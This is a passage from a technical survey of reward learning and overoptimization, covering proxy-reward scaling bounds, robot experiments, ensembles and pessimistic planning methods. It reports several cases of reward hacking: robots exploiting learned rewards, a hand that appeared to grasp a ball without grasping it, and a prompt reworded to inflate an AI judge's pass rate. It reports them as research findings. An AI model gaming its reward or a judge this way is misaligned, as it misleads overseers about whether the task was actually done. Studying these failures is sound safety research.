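The linear theory explains the rising part of the curve well. Suppose the features of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with covariance Σ₀, and optimization shifts their average by d without changing their spread. Then

K = ½ · dᵀΣ₀⁻¹d

so √(2K) is the length of the displacement, measured in the starting model's own spread. For given K, the learner shifts its features in whichever direction raises the proxy most. This gives

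true gain = (correlation of proxy and true reward) · σ · √(2K)

where σ is the standard deviation of true reward among the starting answers, and the correlation is over the same answers.

The true gain is linear in √K. Errors in the weights reduce the correlation and so the slope, but the gain keeps rising as long as the correlation is positive. This is the earlier case of a learner that can move equally far in every direction and wastes effort without doing harm. Gao and colleagues likewise show that regressional Goodhart with normal noise can't make the gold score turn down. They attribute the fall that β describes mainly to extremal Goodhart.

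Rare answers can cause such a fall. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers has a defect that people would hate, but the proxy scores those answers above all others because its training comparisons never included the defect. A batch of ten answers almost never contains a defective one, but a batch of 8,192 contains at least one 56 percent of the time, and the proxy then picks it. If people compared 600 pairs, or 1,200 answers, there is an 11 percent chance that any of them had the defect. With 300,000 pairs, about 60 of the answers would have it. A learner that searches through many more answers than people compared is therefore likely to find features whose weights the comparisons left undetermined.

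The parcel robot faces a more extreme version of this problem, because choosing the best of n operator routes could never produce F, however large n is. A language model gives almost every possible answer some small probability, so enough search can produce almost any answer.

### How much gain the comparisons can support

Gao and colleagues didn't find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model and tested it. In their model there are many possible answers, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons and picks a relevant answer, staying within a divergence budget K of a starting policy that knows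 nothing about the rewards. Its expected gain over that policy is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part of the proof that concerns the data runs as follows.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers.
2. Take an answer that nobody compared. The labels depend only on the rewards of the compared answers and on random errors by the raters, and this answer's reward is independent of both. Its expected reward given the labels is therefore still μ. Picking it brings no gain on average, however highly the proxy scores it.
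3. Any gain must come from compared answers that are relevant to the prompt, and on average there are at most 2pM of these. Even a learner that knew their exact rewards could do no better than pick the best one.
4. Let Z be the best one's advantage over μ, or zero if none beats μ. For any t > 0, exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over these answers, where R is an answer's reward. Each term of the sum averages exp(t²σ²/2), so the average of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).
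5. Taking logarithms and dividing by t bounds the average of Z by log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2. The value of t that makes this smallest gives σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

A similar argument limits the gain to σ√(2K) for a divergence budget K, which matches the straight line above when the correlation is perfect. Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that achieve this growth up to a constant factor. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as √min{log M, K}.

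Returns to more data diminish quickly. If one answer in a hundred is relevant, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit from about 2.3 to 4.2 standard deviations. The formula also suggests a divergence budget of about log(pM). A larger budget doesn't raise the limit and risks overoptimization. In best-of-n, K grows like log n, so twice as many comparisons justify searching about twice as many answers.

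In step 2's model, an answer that nobody compared is average, so a learner that drifts toward such answers loses its gain but does no worse than the starting policy. The parcel robot's situation differs because its unexplored routes, such as F, can be much worse than average. The independence assumption also doesn't hold for a linear reward, for the same reason as in Marklund and colleagues' theorem.

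To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A language model wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave up to 300,000 comparisons. On 128 new prompts, they took the best of up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached. They also tried a method that makes high-scoring answers more likely without always picking the top one.

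When the labels were correct, a curve in √log M explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak score, for every proxy size and both methods. When noise changed about a third of the labels, the same curve explained about 95 to 96 percent. Curves proportional to M or √M fitted much worse. For the smallest proxy with correct labels and best-of-n, they explained only 57 and 80 percent, respectively.

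For that proxy, log M fitted almost as well as √log M, at 99.0 percent compared with 99.2, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. √log M fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies with correct labels. The experiments therefore give strong evidence that gains grow slowly with data, and weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The test prompts were also new, so the gold model had compared essentially none of the answers that the proxies ranked. If rewards were independent between answers, the proxies would have gained nothing. They succeeded because features let them apply what they had learned to new answers. Aouad and colleagues use p as a stylized measure of how well comparisons generalize across prompts. An "answer nobody compared" is then better understood as a kind of answer that nobody compared, which is much closer to an undetermined direction.

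### Accurate rewards that produce bad behavior

Some of the best evidence for the analogy comes from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons of robot movements, labeled using a known true reward. They then trained one robot on the learned reward and another on the true one.

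| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the bad behavior than for the behavior trained on the true reward. The fault was therefore in the learned reward, and better optimization would not have fixed it.

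In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun quickly. Joint speed doesn't matter to the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training movements, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. This barely affected accuracy, because none of those movements involved such fast spinning. The optimized robot spun so fast that the error outweighed everything else in the learned reward. Removing the irrelevant features greatly improved its behavior.

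Tien and colleagues found that accuracy was a poor guide to which rewards were safe to optimize. Some models with 99.5 percent accuracy produced worse behavior than models trained on less data with 98.5 percent accuracy. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found weak evidence that proxies with equal prediction error on test comparisons are about equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of training data. The two results may be compatible, because Gao and colleagues' proxies all learned from the same kind of comparisons and so probably had similar gaps, whereas Tien and colleagues also varied the features and the raters' errors.

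Equally accurate reward models can also produce different policies for a reason unrelated to undetermined weights. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that accuracy depends only on how a model ranks answers. If a model ranks them correctly but gives them nearly equal scores, optimization makes little progress. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models lead to slow learning and others work well. A difference between two trained policies is therefore weak evidence for the analogy unless the learned reward scores the bad behavior higher, as it does in the robot tasks.

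A common precaution is to train an *ensemble*, a group of separate reward models, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. Aouad and colleagues cite studies in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, including *Helping or Herding?* by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), which concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. The linear theory suggests why they do not eliminate it. Suppose we fit the parcel robot's weights five times, each time to a different sample of the operator's choices, with the same small penalty on large weights. All five fits set the near-pass weight to zero, so all five rank F as the best route. Disagreement reveals an undetermined weight only if something causes the models to give it different values.

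If gaps in the comparisons cause the fall, new comparisons of the optimized model's answers should reduce it. Gao and colleagues predicted that dividing the same distance among k rounds would add βs·log k to the final score, at least up to some number of rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tested the effect of new comparisons over several rounds with a gold model. Overoptimization shrank as the reward models came closer to the gold model, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and some overoptimization remained. Missing comparisons therefore seem to explain a substantial part of the problem, but probably not all.

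### Where the analogy breaks down

The comparisons used to train a reward model can be consistently wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) describes how reward models learn to favor an authoritative tone or certain formatting because these reliably won people's approval. If another AI system makes the comparisons, the reward model inherits that system's blind spots.

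Suppose a confident tone is worth nothing, but raters treat it as worth 0.5. As with the inattentive operator, more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong weight. Pessimism doesn't help much either, because the true weight of zero soon falls outside the range of weights that fit the data.

Experiments with a gold model exclude human labeling error, because they define the gold model's score as the true reward. They show that reward models can be overoptimized even when every label is correct. They can't show how much human error contributes in real systems, which Gao and colleagues call the main limitation of their work. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it.

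Zhu and colleagues also hold the features fixed, while developers usually train every layer of the reward model. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of comparisons at 90,000 and enlarged the proxy, β fell. Since the comparisons hadn't changed, the larger networks must have learned better features or generalized better to cases the comparisons didn't cover. For nonlinear rewards, Zhu and colleagues' error bound contains a term that doesn't shrink with more comparisons, and they leave open whether anyone can remove it.

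The itch-scratching robot shows how much features can matter. More comparisons, a larger network, correct labels and the removal of irrelevant features did not make it succeed. Its performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether it had successfully scratched. The network already had the information to compute this feature but hadn't learned to.

The feeding robot failed because its reward had the wrong shape. Most training movements approached the person's mouth from the front. On that side, signed distance from the mouth predicts the labels almost as well as absolute distance, but it keeps falling once the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward therefore favored moving the spoon behind the person's head. No single weight on signed distance is right on both sides of the mouth. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a change of regime rather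 than an undetermined weight. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for language models, in which longer answers are better only up to a point.

The normal distribution is also only an approximation. Aouad and colleagues examined the gold scores for four prompts and found all four distributions skewed toward low scores. Their formula contains a square root because the best of many normal draws improves roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If the upper tail were exponential, the best draw would improve in proportion to the logarithm instead. The growth rate therefore depends on the upper tail, where data are scarce.

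Finally, some exploitable errors lie close to the starting model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a deployed system in which an AI judge checked explanations of defects. A revised prompt raised the pass rate from 23.1 to 80.0 percent through a small change in the text, using words the judge favored, while the precision of the defect reports stayed the same. Wahi also notes that adding the same constant to every score makes a proxy wrong everywhere but does no harm. Distance from the starting model therefore can't measure the danger unless we know something about where the proxy's errors are.

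The gold-model experiments show that the amount of data and the size of the reward model both matter, and the robot experiments show that the choice of features does too. None of these experiments measures how much of the overoptimization in a system trained on human judgments comes from undetermined weights and how much from raters' mistakes or poor features.

A developer can still use the linear theory as a partial check. Let Σ be the covariance of the differences in last-layer features between compared answers. Then √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d) measures how far optimization has moved the answers relative to those differences. A large value is a good reason to distrust the proxy's predicted gain, but a small value is a much weaker reason to trust it, because the features may not distinguish a good answer from a bad one, and the raters may have preferred the bad one.

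## Choosing a policy when many weightings fit

A long displacement in poorly determined directions is a good reason to doubt a predicted gain, but the designer still has to pick a policy. So far the parcel robot has ranked its routes with a single estimate, (1, −2, 0), although many other weight vectors explain the operator's choices equally well. The designer can instead score each route under many of these vectors.

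### Checking the spread

The operator's choices put the energy weight between −3 and −1. They set no limits on the near-pass weight, so the designer has to supply some. Suppose the designer is confident that the operator doesn't like near passes, and that avoiding one is worth at most ten parcels. The near-pass weight then lies between −10 and 0. With weight vectors spread evenly over both ranges, the gains over B are:

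| Option | Highest gain | Average gain | 5th percentile | Lowest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 11 | 0 | −9 | −11 |
| F | 22 | −25 | −65.5 | −72 |

Under the single estimate, F would gain 20. The table shows that F's gain could be anywhere from −72 to 22, depending on weights that the demonstrations don't determine, while D gains 4 whatever those weights are.

Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) ran this kind of check on Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, starts with a *prior*, the probability of each weight vector before any data arrive. It then updates the prior to a *posterior*, which shifts probability toward the vectors that explain the data well.

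1. A neural network learns to summarize each game screen in 64 features. The researchers then freeze it, so the reward is linear in those features.
2. Twelve demonstrations, ranked from worst to best, give 66 pairs. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of these rankings under any weight vector.
3. A sampling algorithm draws weight vectors from the posterior. Drawing 100,000 takes about five minutes on a laptop, because each one needs only a few dot products.
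4. To check a policy, the researchers estimate its feature expectations once and multiply them by every sampled vector.

Refitting the parcel robot's weights to new samples of the same choices gave a near-pass weight of zero every time. Sampling the weights from a posterior instead leaves the near-pass weight as spread out as it was in the prior.

In the shooting game Beam Rider, Brown and colleagues compared an agent at different stages of training with a policy that never presses a button:

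| Policy | Average estimated value | 5th percentile | True score | Length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent early in training | 17.1 | 7.9 | 481 | 1,373 |
| Agent later in training | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 | 2,965 |
| Does nothing | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 | 99,994 |

Doing nothing looks best when reward is averaged over the sampled vectors. It receives only about 0.001 per step, but this adds up because the game runs for almost 100,000 steps before the emulator stops it. Under some of the vectors, the reward is instead about −0.016 per step, which produces a very large loss over a game of the same length.

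The check can also wrongly flag a good policy. In Breakout, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the policy trained on the most probable reward had a 5th percentile of −370.2, but its true score was 401, compared with 32 for the best demonstration. A policy that never released the ball had a 5th percentile of 1.0, but its true score was zero. Brown and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations never reached the upper bricks, so the rankings couldn't rule out a reward for hitting only the lower ones. A wide spread therefore means that the data are insufficient to tell whether a policy is good.

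The 5th percentile is also hard to interpret without a comparison. In the racing game Enduro, a good human demonstration had a 5th percentile of −113, and one that involved ramming other cars had −214, so a rule that rejected every negative value would have rejected the good demonstration as well.

### Worst cases and averages

The *pessimistic choice* is the policy with the highest worst-case value over the consistent weights. For the ranges above, the worst gains are 4 for D, −11 for E and −72 for F, so the robot picks D, which is also the best route under the operator's true weights.

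The alternative is to pick the policy with the highest average gain. D wins again, with an average gain of 4, compared with 0 for E and −25 for F. This is partly luck, because the midpoints of the two ranges happen to equal the operator's true weights of −2 and −5. Value is linear in the weights, so averaging a policy's value over many weight vectors gives the same result as calculating its value with the average vector. A designer who averages is therefore still planning with a single estimate, though it may be better than the original fit.

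Both choices depend on the range that the designer assumed for the near-pass weight:

| Assumed range of the near-pass weight | Pessimistic choice | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | F | F |
| −2 to 0 | E | F |
| −5 to 0 | D | E |
| −10 to 0 | D | D |
| −10 to 10 | D | F |
| No lower limit, up to 0 | D | Undefined |

The operator's choices fit every row equally well, so the robot's choice depends on the designer's prior. If the designer wrongly assumes that a near pass is no worse than losing one parcel, even the pessimistic robot drives F. With a range of −10 to 10, the average near-pass weight is zero, the same as in the original estimate, so averaging again leads to F. Averaging protects the operator here only because the designer already knew that near passes are bad.

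Without a lower limit, any route with a near pass could be arbitrarily bad, so the robot would turn down a thousand extra parcels to avoid a single near pass. It can still choose D because D has no near passes. If every improvement on B involved a near pass, the pessimistic robot would never improve on the operator.

Averaging over several learned reward models has a similar limit. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, analyze a pool of models that choose between two answers. By their formula, if each model alone is right 84 percent of the time, ten with independent errors are right about 99.9 percent of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, accuracy never rises above about 92 percent, however many models are added. They recommend diverse models and set each model's share of the vote using a small sample of true rewards.

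### Inverse reward design

Worst-case planning also works for rewards that people write by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the fact that designers write a reward with a training environment in mind. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what they want in that environment, but much weaker evidence of what they want elsewhere.

Suppose the designer writes weights w̃, and a robot that optimizes them in the training environment has feature expectations μ̃. The model assumes that the probability of writing w̃ is proportional to

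exp(β · w*·μ̃)

where β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. The true weights enter only through their value for behavior in the training environment. If that environment has no lava, a true reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would lead the designer to write the same weights with the same probability.

This probability is hard to compute exactly because it requires a sum over every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it by computing how the robot would behave under the written reward in the training environment, then running inverse reinforcement learning as if that behavior had been demonstrated β times. The written reward therefore leaves the same kinds of weights undetermined as a demonstrator would.

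An experiment tested the method on grid maps. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the written reward favored reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The test maps also contained lava, which covered 5 percent of the area. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive through the lava when that was the shorter route. A robot that instead sampled weight vectors from the posterior and planned for the worst of them went around the lava.

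In another version, two sensors agreed about the terrain during training. On the test maps, lava registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The training data couldn't show which sensor to trust, so the cautious robot went to a target that registered as a target on both.

The hardest version had no feature for lava. Each cell produced 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a linear reward to examples of dirt, grass and target. The cautious robot still avoided lava, because some rewards that penalized lava's numbers fit the training map as well as the designer's reward did. All the methods did much worse when the designer first ran the 50 numbers through a terrain classifier, partly because the classifier labeled some lava cells as targets.

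How the planner finds the worst case matters in practice. If it scores a whole path with a single sampled weight vector, it finds the worst case only if some sample is bad for every kind of cell on that path. With ten independent undetermined weights, there is a one in ten billion chance that a random sample has all ten in the worst tenth of their ranges, so samples can badly understate the worst case. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found it substantially more robust to take the worst vector separately at each step, which is also more conservative.

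The pessimistic robot's choice also depends on the reference point, which is the set of features the designer subtracts from every route's features. This subtraction can change which route has the best worst case, though not which has the best average. The parcel robot's gains so far are relative to B. Relative to E, the worst gain is zero for E, −7 for D, −11 for B and −61 for F, so the pessimistic robot would choose E. D ranks below E because the near-pass weight might be zero, in which case D would give up eight parcels for very little. In the grid experiments, the best reference was the average features of the robot's behavior in the training environment. The corresponding reference for the parcel robot is the operator's route.

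### Trading the average against the tail

Planning only for the worst case can produce absurd caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, give that example and propose a compromise. Their method, BROIL, maximizes

λ · (average value) + (1 − λ) · (average value over the worst few percent of weights)

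The second average is the *conditional value at risk*. With λ = 1 the learner ignores risk, and with λ = 0 it optimizes only for the lower tail.

Suppose the parcel robot's near-pass weight lies between −5 and 0. E then gains 5 on average, but about −0.1 when averaged over the worst 5 percent of weights. D gains 4 by both measures. The robot picks E if λ is above about 0.8, and D otherwise. It never picks F, which loses 2.5 on average and much more over the worst 5 percent.

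One test problem is a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. Leaving an old machine alone costs little on average but has a small chance of costing a great deal. With λ = 1, the factory never replaces anything. With λ = 0, it always replaces parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved the tail while slightly lowering the average value.

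The reference point also changes the learner's policy in a second problem. A demonstrator crosses a grid on white cells and avoids red ones, which shows that red is worse but not by how much. In a part of the grid with no demonstrations, the quickest way out crosses red. With λ = 0 and no reference, the learner takes a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells may also carry a large penalty and a detour crosses more of them. When BROIL measures value relative to the demonstrator, the learner avoids red completely.

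BROIL can solve problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. It still needs a prior, a value for λ and a definition of the tail, none of which come from the demonstrations. Brown and colleagues state that BROIL does not guarantee safety.

### Using known signs

Sometimes a designer knows only which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, show that this is enough for a learner to do at least as well as the demonstrator, up to estimation error. They flip the sign of the bad features so that every weight is positive or zero, then choose the policy with the largest worst-case gain over the demonstrator. This gain can't be negative, because the learner could always match the demonstrator. If some policy improves every feature, the gain is positive whatever the weights are.

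In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, the designer told the learner that speed was good and that collisions and leaving the road were bad. One demonstrator drove slowly, hit 2.23 cars per second and was constantly off the road. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this behavior faithfully. Syed and Schapire's learner drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road.

For the parcel robot, knowing each feature's sign again rules out E and F. The method still leaves a tie between B and D, because all the weight might be on energy, where the two are equal. Knowing that parcels have some positive value breaks the tie in favor of D. If the designer doesn't know a feature's sign, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the learner goes back to mimicking the demonstrator.

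### Staying close to the demonstrator

A designer can also subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the demonstrator. Like the rule that stops optimization at a given angle, the penalty directly limits how far the learner goes. Its effect on directions that the demonstrations leave undetermined depends on how the designer measures the difference in behavior.

Developers of language models usually penalize the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the *action distributions*, meaning the probabilities that the two policies assign to each action in the same state. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend comparing occupancy measures instead. If q is the share of discounted time that the demonstrator spends on an action in a state, and p is the learner's share, the *chi-squared divergence* is

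χ² = Σ (p − q)²/q

The division by q makes it expensive to spend time where the demonstrator rarely went, and impossible where the demonstrator never went.

This limits the displacement most tightly in the directions where the demonstrator varied least. For any combination v of the features, let c be its average under the demonstrator, σᵥ its standard deviation from moment to moment, and d the displacement per unit of time.

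1. The displacement along v is v·d = Σ (p − q)(v·φ).
2. Both p and q add up to 1, so subtracting c changes nothing: v·d = Σ (p − q)(v·φ − c).
3. Multiply one factor by √q and divide the other by it: v·d = Σ [√q · (v·φ − c)] · [(p − q)/√q].
4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, |v·d| ≤ σᵥ · √χ².

If the combination varied only slightly, the learner can change it only slightly, and if it never varied, σᵥ is zero and the learner can't change it at all. The chi-squared penalty therefore limits displacement where the weights are likely to be undetermined. The same inequality implies that √χ² is at least √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d), the distance that also appears in the coverage condition for reward models. Here Σ is the moment-to-moment covariance of the features.

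Laidlaw and colleagues use these steps to prove a guarantee about true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions of a starting policy, which plays the demonstrator's part here. Then

(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √(1 − r²) · √χ²]

where both standard deviations are also taken under the starting policy. A learner that makes the right side positive must have improved on the starting policy. However, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct environments where some policy raises both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy makes the right side positive.

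A penalty on action distributions gives much weaker protection, because one unusual action can change everything that follows. Suppose the operator turns into the busy aisles at a certain junction in one shift out of a thousand, and the robot does so in every shift. The KL penalty at that junction is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. Averaged over a shift of 1,000 steps, the penalty is only 0.007, however long the robot then spends among people. The value of √χ² grows with that time, from about 3 if each visit to the busy aisles takes up 1 percent of a shift to 22 if it takes up half. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for a very broad class of action penalties, there is an environment where the penalized score goes up while true reward falls below that of the starting policy.

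Even on occupancy measures, KL penalizes visits to situations that were rare for the demonstrator less than √χ² does. Suppose the learner spends 10 percent of its time in a situation where the demonstrator spent 0.01 percent. The KL divergence is about 0.6 and √χ² is about 10. If the demonstrator's share of time there were 10,000 times smaller, KL would rise only to 1.5, while √χ² would rise to 1,000.

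The chi-squared penalty can give the robot too much freedom, because the spread σᵥ includes variation from any cause. Near passes might have varied, for example, only because the number of people in the aisles did. The penalty also treats all new situations alike. The robot's better order of stops in D may lead to states the operator never visited, and the penalty would then rule out both D and F. Measuring distance in features avoids this. Subtracting two standard errors from each predicted gain leaves 3 for D and rules out E and F, because their standard errors are unbounded.

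A chi-squared penalty turns out to be closely related to the pessimistic choice. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* considers every reward that has a correlation of r with the proxy under the reference policy. If we scale the rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 there, the worst value of a policy is

r · (proxy value) − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − (proxy value)²)

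This is a penalized objective much like the one from Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to states and actions that the reference policy reaches. Elsewhere the worst reward can be arbitrarily bad, for the same reason that the near-pass weight had no lower bound. The study also has a version for linear rewards with known features, which lets a designer see the worst-case weights. In five environments, both versions had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, though the comparison somewhat favors the new methods because they optimize the worst case directly.

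Laidlaw and colleagues measured true reward in five tasks, including the traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators that Pan and colleagues used. Higher values are better, and the traffic and insulin figures are in thousands.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
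| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language-model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not measured |

Without a penalty, every learner did worse than its starting policy. The insulin task shows most clearly why the choice of penalty matters. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step took almost the same actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

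The evidence for language models is weaker. When a model writes a single answer and stops, the two ways of comparing policies are equivalent, so only the difference between KL and chi-squared remains. That difference is 0.13, which is smaller than the variation between KL training runs. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter more for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

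### Does caution give up the improvement?

If every safeguard pulls the learner back toward the demonstrator, it may seem that the designer might as well have settled for matching.

A cautious parcel robot keeps D's gain, which depends only on the parcel weight, and gives up the possible gains from E and F, which depend on the near-pass weight being close to zero. If the operator doesn't mind near passes, F gains 20, which is 16 more than D. If the true near-pass weight is −5, F loses 25, which is 29 worse than D. With only these two possibilities, F is the better bet on average if the designer is more than about 64 percent sure that the operator doesn't mind, but the demonstrations don't justify that much confidence.

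The tasks in the table above allow a rough estimate of how much improvement is lost by using the chi-squared penalty, compared with training on the true reward. With the penalty, the learner achieved about 84 percent as much improvement over the starting policy in traffic and 86 percent in the insulin task, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, it did slightly better than the learner trained on the true reward. These figures are optimistic because Laidlaw and colleagues report the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and a designer who can't measure true reward can't choose the strength that way.

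Caution can even improve performance on the task. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous movements and tested it on a simulated robot arm. The arm had to reach a target on a tabletop that also had a region of unknown value. No demonstration entered the region, so its weight ranged from −1 to 1 in the posterior, while the target's weight was clearly positive. In the tests, the region sometimes lay between the arm and the target. The table gives the average number of steps, out of 200, that the arm spent at the target and in the region.

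| How the learner used the posterior | Steps in the unknown region | Steps at the target |
|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting weights | 28.4 | 16.8 |
| Average weights | 13.5 | 94.5 |
| BROIL, with λ = 0.15 | 1.7 | 102.0 |

Both the best-fitting and the average weights gave the unknown region a positive value, although the demonstrations contained no information about it. The cautious arm avoided the region and reached the target at least as well. Its lead over the arm with average weights was small compared with the variation between trials, so the experiment shows only that caution did not make the policy worse at reaching the target.

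A second task gives better evidence of a benefit. A robot had to collect trash inside a white area and stay out of a gray border. It learned from only three comparisons, in which time spent in the white area correlated with good behavior. The best-fitting reward gave a small positive weight to being in the white area, and the robot using it mostly stayed there and collected an average of 2.6 pieces. Many other weightings consistent with the comparisons gave that time zero or negative weight, so the cautious robot couldn't rely on waiting there, and it collected 8.4 pieces. Javed and colleagues again report the best value of λ, here 0.8.

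Caution helps in these cases because the learner was earning estimated reward from a feature that didn't matter. When an unfamiliar feature is valuable, caution makes the learner miss it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unknown terrain because it might be lava will also avoid a pot of gold. Very heavy caution can also make a policy less safe. In one navigation task, Javed and colleagues found that λ = 0 did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail, because training became unstable.

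In Breakout, a designer who rejected every policy with a poor 5th percentile would have lost one that scored 401 and kept policies that scored 41 or less. No choice of λ can separate such a policy from a harmful one with the same spread, because the difference depends on weights that the data don't determine. When Brown and colleagues added one ranked game from the high-scoring policy and one from the policy that did nothing, the high-scoring policy's 5th percentile rose from −370.2 to 289.1, and the other's fell from 1.0 to −13.5.

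## Asking for the trade-offs that are missing

Instead of guessing a range for the near-pass weight, the parcel robot's designer can ask for the missing information, as with the extra ranked games in Breakout.

### Choosing what to ask

Comparing A, B and C again would reveal nothing about near passes. Randomly chosen questions often have the same problem. When Larian and colleagues taught rewards on grid maps containing lava, randomly sampled pairs of paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched, which made many of the comparisons uninformative.

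Comparing B with F does help. F delivers 24 more parcels for two more units of energy and nine near passes, so an operator who prefers B shows that

24w₁ + 2w₂ + 9w₃ ≤ 0

With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −2, the near-pass weight is at most about −2.2. That bound is enough to reject F, although the weight could still be −3 or −300.

The robot must then choose between D and E, so a different first question might have been better. Suppose the near-pass weight is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 0 and the operator answers without error. The last two columns list the routes that could still be best after each answer.

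| Question | Weight at which the operator is indifferent | Prefers fewer near passes | Prefers more near passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B or F? | −2.2 | D, E | E, F |
| D or F? | −1.8 | D, E | E, F |
| D or E? | −3 | D | E, F |
| Accept two near passes for ten parcels? | −5 | D | D, E, F |

The last question splits the range in half, so its answer gives one bit of information about the weight, the most a yes-or-no answer can give. "D or E?" gives 0.88 bits, but it identifies the best route 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the last question. If the operator prefers D to E, D is the best route for any energy weight between −3 and −1, so the robot doesn't need a more precise estimate of either weight.

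Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, 2024) criticize the common practice of asking the question that reveals the most about the weights. Many different weights lead to the same behavior, so some of those questions are wasted, especially if the learner will use the reward in a new setting. Their method instead chooses a question after which the remaining plausible weights should all lead to similar behavior in that setting. It clearly outperformed the standard approach in a simulation with 15 features, ten of which had a different distribution in the new setting.

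A method by Wilde and colleagues finds the two plausible weight vectors for which mistaking one for the other would lose the most reward, then asks the person to compare the best route for each. For the parcel robot, the two near-pass weights are 0 and −10, and the operator is asked to choose between routes D and F. Taking D when the weight is 0 loses 16, and taking F when it is −10 loses 74. If the operator prefers D, a robot that takes D can lose at most about 2.4 compared with the best route. The drawback is that the learner must be able to compute the best behavior for any weights it considers.

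The options in a question can be made-up feature totals instead of real routes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use such totals in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* and ask which of two outcomes is better. They let the outcomes differ in at most two features, which they expect to make the comparison easier. The parcel robot's designer could ask, for example, whether the operator would accept a near pass for four extra parcels.

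For error-free answers, they calculate the smallest and largest difference in value between two outcomes over all the consistent weights. If both have the same sign, every consistent weight vector ranks the pair the same way and the question is useless. Among the remaining pairs, they prefer the one with the widest range. B and F do well on this measure because F's value minus B's ranges from −72 to 22 when the energy weight can also vary. But a wide range doesn't guarantee an informative answer. With the parcel weight fixed at 1, an offer of one parcel for 30 near passes has a range of 300, yet refusing it shows only that the near-pass weight is below about −0.03.

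In tests with simulated preferences, rewards learned from comparisons between made-up outcomes were as accurate as rewards learned from the same number of comparisons between real trajectories. The tests covered pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and highway driving.

### Finding what the demonstrator neglected

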